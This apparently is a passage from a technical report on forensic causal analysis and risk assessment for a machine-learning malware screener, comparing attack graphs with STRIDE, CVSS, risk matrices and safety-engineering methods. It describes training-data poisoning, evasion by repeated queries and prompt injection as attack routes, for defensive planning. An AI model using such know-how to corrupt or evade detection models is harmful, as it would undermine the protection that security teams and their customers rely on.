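Automatic retraining caused the altered store to corrupt the model, but this conclusion depends on what the staff would have done without it. If an engineer would have retrained the model by hand on the same data, the model would have been corrupted either way, so the rule is M = A and the automatic setting is not a cause.

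### Authorisation and blame

Soloviev and Halpern use nested causes to define authorisation: an untrusted variable may cause a privileged outcome only if a trusted variable causes that causal relation to hold. In their example, Alice repairs her boss Bob's computer and changes the desktop to her favourite colour. Bob's silence authorised the change if Alice would have left the desktop alone had he objected. If she would instead have spitefully chosen the opposite colour, his silence did not authorise it, because her taste would have determined the colour either way. Her two possible responses to an objection correspond to the two lamps.

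Taken literally, this definition implies that the company authorised the altered store to corrupt its model, since it could have switched retraining off. That seems wrong, because the company agreed to learn from the store, not from whatever an intruder put there, and it didn't know about the intruder. The formula accounts for whether a party could have prevented something, but not whether it knew about it.

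The reverse statement, A ⇝ (R ⇝ M), means that the intruder caused routine retraining to corrupt the model. This describes the offence better, but the two statements are equally true because the rule treats A and R alike. The case resembles another of Soloviev and Halpern's examples, in which an official is authorised to release government secrets but takes a bribe to do so. Giving people money is also legal, but the bribe must not decide whether the secret reaches the press. To tell an offence from a permitted action, the investigator needs a policy that states whom the company trusts, because the equations don't contain that information.

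Delegation adds another level. Suppose the operator lets a data team stop any training run. The team acts on the operator's authority only if the operator can take that power away again, which gives

operator ⇝ (team ⇝ (store ⇝ model))

Attackers can also exploit the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it. Du and Chen describe an insider who sends a harmful command only if an innocent colleague's message is present, which makes the message a "but for" cause of the harm. Their system therefore checks separately whether each party broke a duty, and it traces the colleague's involvement back to the insider. The training server in the example system is in the same position as the colleague, since it caused the corruption by working as intended.

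### The evidence an investigator needs

Most of the necessary records exist only if the company decided to keep them before the incident.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who changed the training data, and when? | Write log and hourly copies of the feature store |
| Which model judged the file? | Version number saved with each verdict, and the saved models |
| Did the attacker test the file against the service? | Query log with copies of the uploads |
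| Did the slow model run? | Log of each step in the prediction service |
| How did the intruder reach the store? | Web server, firewall and database logs |

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer catalogue, including partly prepared data, training checkpoints and old test results. It leaves the stages of a system's life unordered so that investigators don't ignore records from stages after the one in which the crime took place.

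The query log may contain hundreds of similar uploads if the attacker estimated the gradient, but only one if they packed the file and it passed on the first try.

Timing can also rule out a cause. An alteration at 3:10 pm can't have corrupted a model trained at 3 pm, but an ordinary AND node doesn't specify the order of its steps. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026), which uses attack trees to identify attacks in progress, describes an extended attack tree with a sequential AND node, whose steps must happen in a given order.

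With hourly copies, the investigators can run the original file through all 720 models from the past 30 days. If the file starts to pass at a particular hour, they compare that hour's training data with the previous hour's, then remove the suspicious examples and retrain. Training usually involves chance, so one run isn't enough. If the file passed 17 of 20 models trained with the suspicious examples and 1 of 20 trained without them (illustrative figures), that would be strong evidence that the examples corrupted the model. If the counts were 17 and 16, the poison would have been present without being the cause, which is why finding it in the store establishes only AC1.

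Researchers call this kind of tracing "poisoning forensics." *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that several methods rely on gradients saved during training, which the developers of code-completion models don't keep.

Investigators outside the company can do much less. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product. Poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection or a model update could each cause this behaviour. The model's provider can compare model weights and trace the training data, the firm that uses the model has only logs and prompts, and a regulator may see only inputs and outputs. The customer with the locked computers has the same access as the regulator, and can't even repeat the original query if the company has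 since replaced the model.

Even an investigator with complete access may not find the cause if the records omit the decisive event. Du and Chen built pairs of simulated incidents with identical messages, but a second command took effect in only one incident of each pair. Any method that reads only the messages gives the same answer for both incidents and so gets one wrong. The four replays of the ransomware file have the same limitation, since only the slow model's log distinguishes the two incidents.

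Asking a language model to name the culprit is risky. In Du and Chen's simulated accidents with no culprit, language-model judges blamed someone in every run, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

An intruder may also falsify the records. Du and Chen's system has each party sign its messages and adds them to a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Its guarantees assume that attackers never steal a signing key and that all influence passes through the recorded messages. An intruder who controls the web server could probably use the server's key, so the company should keep at least one copy of the logs in storage that the server can't write to.

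Few investigators work this way yet. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, found no validated causal model for the activity records that computers keep, and no use of actual causation on the graphs built from them. Chakraborty and colleagues note that tools for tracing faults in large web services follow dependencies without testing what would have happened otherwise. In their worked example, they identify a database error as the cause of a failed web page, but their test holds the page in its error state, so removing the database error could not make the page load. The test gives the result they wanted if nothing is held fixed.

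*Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) automates checking whether an event was an actual cause, and applies the method to cases such as the theft of a master key, with up to eight suspected insiders. For models of this size, computing power is a smaller obstacle than turning logs into variables and rules that the parties accept.

### Updating the graph

When diagnosing an incident, the analyst should first correct the graph's structure. If the intruder entered through a previously unknown flaw in the prediction service, the analyst adds that step. If the original graph had one node for "prediction service", the incident with two models is a reason to split that node.

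The analyst should also update paths that did not cause the incident. In the second incident, the evasion had no effect on the verdict, but the altered file proves that an attacker can fool the slow model. A company that recorded only the cause would lose that information.

Probabilities need more caution, because the company can't add incidents to a success rate unless it also has a way to count failed attacks. When the company's own staff tested poisoning, they succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, or 35%. Counting one successful real attack as another trial would raise the estimate only slightly, to 8 of 21, or 38%. After ten such incidents, the estimate would be 17 of 30, or 57%, even if hundreds of other attempts had failed without anyone noticing.

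## Comparison with standard risk assessment

A company can also assess the example system without a causal model. The usual tools are checklists of threats, severity scores for single flaws, tables of likelihood and impact, and weighted scores for the controls already in place. These take less work than a causal model, and some of them also rank evasion first, as the causal model does. Their results differ more from the causal model's on which countermeasures to buy together.

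### Threat checklists

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft developed for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adapts it to machine learning. The paper identifies how each type of asset could fail and which security property the failure would violate. Each property corresponds to one of the six threats.

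The analyst puts in a list of assets and gets out a list of threats. Five of their asset types fit the example system and produce 17 entries:

| Part of the example system | Type of asset | Threats to check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature store | Labelled data | Spoofing, tampering |
| Training server | Learning algorithm | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Model repository | Trained model | Tampering, denial of service |
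| Prediction service | Deployed model | All six |
| Verdicts | Inferences | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

This list partly covers both published attack paths, since Mauri and Damiani give backdoors as a known attack on labelled data and evasion as one on deployed models. But each entry is separate, so the list doesn't show how a flaw in the web server could lead to a wrong verdict. The result also depends on how the analyst classifies an asset. The list includes information disclosure under "model parameters" but not under "trained model", although the same file contains both. An analyst who classified the repository only as a "trained model" would therefore miss the theft of a model file.

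Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. For three threats, they drew small trees of the conditions an attacker would need, which are partway to an attack graph. One tree revealed a gap in the use of digital signatures. The devices at the plants sign their measurements, so an attacker can't add false ones unnoticed. But the company adds the labels later, so an attacker could still flip them. The example system would have the same gap if the company signed its training examples without their labels.

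Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats with DREAD, which averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The three threats scored 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2. All counted as "medium risk", which gives a manager little help with priorities. Mauri and Damiani note that security experts no longer recommend DREAD as the only method, because the ratings are too subjective.

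The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), an American research group, has published a much longer list. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa et al., 2020) describes 78 risks, sorted by the nine components of a generic system, and suggests controls for many of them. Its top ten begins with adversarial examples, followed by data poisoning. A company that followed this order would start with evasion, as it would with the graph. However, the order is for ML systems in general, so it would stay the same even if the example system accepted queries only from the company's own staff.

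The list is more valuable for identifying risks that the published graph by Bitton and colleagues leaves out. It includes three that are possible in the example system: attackers who change a model's output on the way to the recipient, attackers who steer a model that keeps learning from its inputs, and models that learn from their own output. An analyst who had read the list first would have known to ask about these risks.

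Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday*, a blog post on the Berryville list, objects that the risks overlap and differ in kind. Some are things an attacker could do, some are things that could go wrong, and some are consequences. The post calls the list more of a library than a checklist and suggests working through it would take longer than a STRIDE session. The list has needed updating for newer systems, and BIML published a version for large language models in January 2024.

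ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ML, groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, rather than by component, and includes case studies. For the example system, an analyst could look up each step of the poisoning path and see how attackers or red teams have carried it out. ATLAS also covers the early stages, in which attackers study the target and gather data. MulVAL has no published rules for these stages. However, an analyst can't learn from ATLAS which techniques would work against this system, or how likely they are to succeed.

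### Severity scores for single flaws

CVSS rates one software flaw at a time, and companies often repair the flaws with the highest scores first. In the example system, version 2 of the formula gives 7.5 for the Apache flaw and 6.8 for the injection flaw, assuming that neither requires a login and that each partly compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability. The company would patch the web server first, then fix the feature store and stop, because the scanner has found nothing else.

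Adding the second repair to the first leaves the chance that at least one attack succeeds at 0.610. All of the remaining risk comes from evasion through ordinary queries, which no database of software flaws lists. The graph supports limiting queries and making one repair instead of two.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS, which rates flaws and isn't designed to produce a spending plan. The company also has reasons to patch a public web server that the graph omits, because the graph includes only one harmful outcome. For example, an intruder could steal customer records or take down the website. The two methods can also be combined, as in the NIST attack graphs that take their step probabilities from CVSS. But a sorted list of flaws shouldn't be treated as a list of everything that could go wrong.

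### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

In a risk matrix, the analyst puts each threat into a category for likelihood and another for impact, and reads off a rating from the cell where they meet. Suppose the company uses three equal categories for each, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.61: medium | 0.33: low | 0.201 |
| Poisoning | 0.152: low | 0.66: medium | 0.100 |

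Most matrices give "medium, low" and "low, medium" the same rating, so evasion and poisoning would tie, although evasion has twice the risk. The recommendation also depends on where the category boundaries are. If the harm of evasion were 0.34 instead of 0.33, evasion would move up to "medium, medium" and rank first. With five equal categories, evasion gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and poisoning gets 1 and 4. The products are 8 and 4, which happens to be the right ratio.

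The best-known critique of this method is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In the matrix above, a threat with a likelihood and an impact of 0.34 is "medium, medium", with a risk of 0.116, while one with a likelihood of 0.66 and an impact of 0.33 is only "medium, low", with a risk of 0.218. Cox found that matrices do worst, and can be worse than choosing at random, when more likely hazards are less harmful, which is the case with evasion and poisoning.

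One reply is to repair the matrix. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic categories, so that each one covers the same ratio, such as a factor of two. The analyst then adds the likelihood and impact category numbers. If every category spans a factor r, a threat with likelihood category i and impact category j has a risk between rⁱ⁺ʲ and rⁱ⁺ʲ⁺². A threat whose total is at least two higher always has the greater risk. A threat whose total is only one higher can have the smaller risk, but by no more than a factor of r. With factor-of-two categories, evasion scores one point more than poisoning, which is the correct order, although a one-point difference does not guarantee it.

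Another reply is that rough categories are sometimes all the evidence supports. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) recommends simple ratings for a first look at a new system, when information about threats is vague, and more detailed scales later. It also warns about the boundaries between categories. If one category covers 36 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, scores of 70 and 71 fall into different categories even though they hardly differ, while 36 and 70 share one.

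The causal calculation also starts from rough categories, but it keeps the numbers separate until the end, so an analyst can still vary them.

### Weighted control scores

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, start from the company's defences. The assessor gives each control a base weight b from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity or availability, a number m from 0 to 5 for how much it protects a given asset, and a score S from 0 to 1 for how well the company has implemented it. The relative weight of control i and the protection score of the asset are

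Wᵢ = bᵢmᵢ / Σ bₖmₖ

protection = Σ WᵢSᵢ

The full method does this separately for controls that prevent incidents and controls that respond to them. It then multiplies the results by the value of each asset, so the company can see which valuable assets have weak protection.

The score is a sum, so each control adds the same amount whatever else the company has. Suppose an assessor gives the four countermeasures considered for the example system equal weight in protecting the integrity of verdicts. Each then contributes 0.25. The company has 4 units to spend:

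| Purchase | Protection score | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, feature store fix and screening of training data | 0.75 | 0.610 |
| Query limits and patch | 0.50 | 0.200 |

The set with the higher score leaves three times the chance of a successful attack. All three of its measures protect only against poisoning, so they duplicate one another. The assessor could avoid this ranking by giving query limits more than twice the weight of each of the other controls, but they would need to have already analysed the paths to know to choose that weight.

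Breier and colleagues also propose a way to decide how thoroughly to implement each control, which is to minimise total cost divided by total protection. They assume that cost rises steeply at first, levels off in the middle and rises steeply again:

cost = full cost × ((2S − 1)³ + 1) / 2

For a single control, protection is proportional to S, so the ratio to minimise is proportional to

4S² − 6S + 3

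This is lowest at S = 0.75, regardless of the control's effect or cost. In the worked example with three controls and four assets, the recommended scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the advice seems to come largely from the shape of the cost curve. Partial scores also make little sense for some controls. They suit screening training data, which the company can do more or less thoroughly, but not the Apache flaw, which the company either patches or doesn't.

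The framework works better as an inventory. The assessor has to ask whether anyone checks the origin of the training data, who can change the stored model, and who reviews the logs. The assessor must also document the reasons for omitting a control. Those answers are useful even if the company ignores the total.

### What NIST and ISO guidance allows

SP 800-30 describes a process rather than a formula. The analyst identifies threat sources, the events they could cause, the weaknesses those events would exploit, and predisposing conditions, which make harm more or less likely once an attack has begun. NIST's examples of these conditions are a site in a flood zone and a computer with no network connection. Hourly retraining would be a predisposing condition in the example system.

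Next, the analyst estimates how likely an attack is to begin within a stated period, and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun. The published risks for the two paths omit the first estimate, so a company that followed NIST would have to supply it. The process ends with a documented list of risks. The guide lets the company choose how to combine its ratings, and the order of the list depends on that choice.

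NIST SP 800-30 has much in common with the causal method. It states that harm usually results from a series of events, that some weaknesses matter only after an attacker has exploited others, and that analysing weaknesses together is more useful than analysing each alone. It permits graph-based analysis and names attack trees and fault trees as examples. It also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a defence by waiting, choosing another target, investing more or changing their method. An analyst could therefore carry out nearly every calculation for the example system within an SP 800-30 assessment.

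Swann (2025), a doctoral thesis on graphs in security management, argues that existing frameworks and standards don't model how controls, threats and weaknesses affect one another, and that this often leads to box-ticking. That may well be true of how companies use the standards, but it is too sweeping as a description of SP 800-30, which allows such models without requiring them. The guide's comments on graphs cover events that make other events more likely, but unlike the causal method, they don't distinguish between finding that a company has query limits and giving it query limits.

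ISO's general standards for information security, such as ISO 27001 and ISO 27005, also set out a process. Breier and colleagues point out that the general frameworks predate attacks on ML and so don't take them into account, and in 2022 Mauri and Damiani knew of no set of security controls designed for ML models. In 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO published ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. All three documents cover responsibilities, procedures and records, but a company can choose how it calculates risk. It could therefore be certified for assessing its risks by a defined procedure without having noticed that the two repairs duplicate each other.

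### What the simpler methods do better

A checklist can cover threats for which nobody has a rule or a probability, whereas a missing rule in the graph has the same effect as a probability of zero. The company can write "unknown" beside such a threat on the checklist and assign someone to watch it.

The lists are also much broader. McGraw and colleagues include malicious insiders, copyrighted training data and people who demand the deletion of their records from a trained model. They also include pretrained models with hidden behaviour, and systems that raise so many false alarms that people stop paying attention. NIST adds power failures, human error and natural disasters. An analyst could build a causal model of any of these risks, but only after identifying it.

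Looking beyond the system can also reveal a cheaper remedy. NIST observes that the best way to reduce a risk is sometimes to reorganise the work so that it can continue when a computer fails. For the file screener, that might mean helping customers keep offline backups. Ransomware that got past the model would then do less harm, whether the attacker had used evasion or poisoning. The published graph ends at the wrong verdict, so it has no node that backups could affect.

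The simpler methods leave records that more people can check. NIST recommends writing down the reason for each rating so that another expert can reproduce the result, and a manager or auditor can follow these notes without learning Datalog or probability theory. They would struggle to find a wrong arrow in a large graph, and a precise figure may even discourage them from looking. For example, the 2021 risk equation looks authoritative even though its values are reversed, but the same mistake written as "attacks that work badly are more likely to succeed" would not.

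The simpler methods are also fast. The 17 STRIDE entries require no probabilities, whereas the poisoning rule alone has ten conditions to check. If the company could afford only the patch and the feature store fix, a graph that took weeks to build would save it at most the price of one repair.

### Two causal methods from safety engineering

Safety engineers have also developed causal methods. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a failure develops. Something in the training data or design causes a weakness in the model, the weakness produces a wrong output on certain inputs, and that output leads to an unsafe action unless a later check catches it. Designers can address the causes before deployment, and operators can add checks that keep errors from causing harm.

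Burton's example is a system that detects pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian corresponds to the file screener judging malware "benign". If a model misses pedestrians because it is too sensitive to small changes in its input, Burton suggests adversarial training during design and, during operation, certificates that a small change can't alter the output. If it misses them because it generalises badly, he suggests more balanced training data and a comparison with another sensor. For malware, the comparison could be with a second detector of a different type.

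The company then measures the failure rate λ and compares it with a target:

λ = test inputs on which the system breaks its requirements / all test inputs within its intended use

The system passes if 1 − λ, where λ is its failure rate, exceeds the acceptance criterion. This test suits accidents better than attacks. If one file in 10,000 is an attack and evasion succeeds 61% of the time, attacks add only 0.006 percentage points to the failure rate, and the system could easily pass. If the company tested it on attacks alone, λ would be 61%. Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully describe the inputs a complex system will meet. A further difficulty in security is that attackers choose their inputs because the system fails on them.

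Burton leaves faults in the underlying software and hardware to other safety standards. The poisoned data would appear in his chain as a cause of the model's weakness, but the break-in through the web server would not. His model is also less formal than the causal models used for the example system. It shows where a measure should act but has no rules for calculating the measure's effect.

Systems-theoretic analysis treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a system, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws a hierarchy in which each level sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it, then asks which commands could be unsafe and what might cause them. STPA-Sec adapts this method to security.

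In the example system, staff set the retraining schedule, the training server replaces the model, and the prediction service releases or blocks files. One safety constraint might be "no model trained on altered data may enter service". The analyst would then look for the part that enforces this constraint and find that none does. This finding is useful and doesn't depend on knowing about the Apache flaw. The analysis would also cover people and feedback, such as whether anyone learns that a released file was ransomware.

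In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to medical devices, including d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. They drew the app's connections to the glucose meter, the phone, the cloud service, the patient and the physician, then searched a public database for known flaws in the technology at each point. They found possible entry points in a compatible meter, the wireless and cloud connections, and the phone's operating system. An attacker could use one of these to feed the model false glucose readings without breaking into the model itself.

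The same research group had earlier analyzed 15 devices manually and judged 11 vulnerable to such false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. This is a strong argument for looking beyond the model, similar to the one for including the web server in the file screener's graph. But the group counted devices with a plausible attack route. It didn't carry out the attacks or ask a second team to assess the devices with another method.

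Mitra and colleagues also examined the summaries that manufacturers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration. For over 65% of the ML devices, the summary either gave no information about the security assessment or described a method they considered inadequate. This percentage is not a failure rate for standard methods, because a manufacturer may have done a thorough assessment without mentioning it in a public summary, and Mitra and colleagues were presenting a replacement for the methods they judged inadequate.

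For the company in the example, Burton's method would be most useful for deciding whether the model is good enough to deploy, and STPA-Sec for finding missing safeguards around it. Neither method alone would show that limits and a patch are worth more together than two repairs to the same path.

### Little evidence from direct comparisons

No published study appears to have given one group of analysts a checklist and another a causal graph for the same ML system, then compared their costs, missed threats and agreement. The evidence on each method comes mostly from the people who proposed it. Mauri and Damiani applied their method to one energy system, Breier and colleagues applied theirs to an invented organisation, and Burton's example is a partial table for one function. Bitton and colleagues measured how well eight experts agreed on the severity of attacks, but did not test whether two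 analysts would draw the same graph.

Opdahl and Sindre's *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (2009) compared two methods for finding threats to ordinary software. Misuse cases describe unwanted uses of a system in diagrams and text. Participants found more threats with attack trees but had similar opinions of the two methods, and a person's opinion of a method didn't predict how well they did with it. The results modestly support using attack trees and are a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys. The study didn't cover probabilities, causal predictions or ML.

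Stevanovic and Wachter measured how many types of flaw their automatically built graphs missed, but there is no equivalent figure for STRIDE or the Berryville list on the same exercises. The known error rates therefore also don't show whether a checklist would have done better or worse.

A direct test of checklists against graphs would be possible but would require many teams. Suppose 50% of teams using a checklist would find the most important attack path in a test system, compared with 70% of teams using a graph. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 teams in each group. A smaller study could compare working hours or measure how often two teams using the same method choose the same countermeasures.

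The case for the causal method rests on arithmetic rather than trials, which shows that adding up control scores leads to the wrong purchase if the model of the example system is right. It is an open question whether analysts in practice build correct models often enough to justify the effort.

### A checklist first, then a graph

Because a checklist covers a broad range of risks, the company can use it to decide what belongs in the graph. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to safety engineering. It adapts a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies short guide words such as "no", "less" or "part of" to each function of a system. For an underwater robot that docks by itself, the researchers started with "no action", identified the hazard of an erratic path, and from there identified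 a missing camera signal.

Qi and colleagues apply the guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model and the model's internal parts. They then link the findings across levels, for example from a labelling mistake to low accuracy, and propose a Bayesian network with these findings as nodes to estimate how the problems spread. They present the network as a first attempt, so it shows the order of the work more clearly than the benefit.

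For the file screener, the company could start with the STRIDE entries and the Berryville list and sort what it finds:

| Finding | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Evasion through repeated queries | Model it in the graph |
| Poisoning through the web server | Model it in the graph |
| An intruder who changes verdicts directly | Add a rule to the graph |
| Customers' uploads that enter the training data | Check whether the service saves them, and if so, add a path |
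| An employee who alters labels | Add a path that starts inside the network |
| A legal demand to delete a customer's data | Keep it on the list and assign it to a lawyer |
| A power failure | Keep it on the list and test the backup supply |

Some repairs, such as fixing the feature store, shouldn't wait for the graph. That fix is cheap and blocks both routes to the training data. Query limits cost more and may drive customers away, so the company has good reason to calculate their effect before imposing them.

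As a rule, a graph is worth building if it could change an expensive decision. This is most likely when several attacks share a step, when one countermeasure may make another redundant, or when attackers can easily switch paths. If a threat has a single cause and an obvious remedy, an entry on the list is enough. NIST warns that attack trees can generate large numbers of nearly identical scenarios. The analyst should group these and model one from each group, so that a reviewer can still read the graph.

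Each threat left off the graph needs an owner and a review date. When the company adds a second model, starts saving customers' uploads or lets an agent release files from quarantine, it should return to the checklist before recalculating any probabilities, because the change may introduce a threat that has no node yet.
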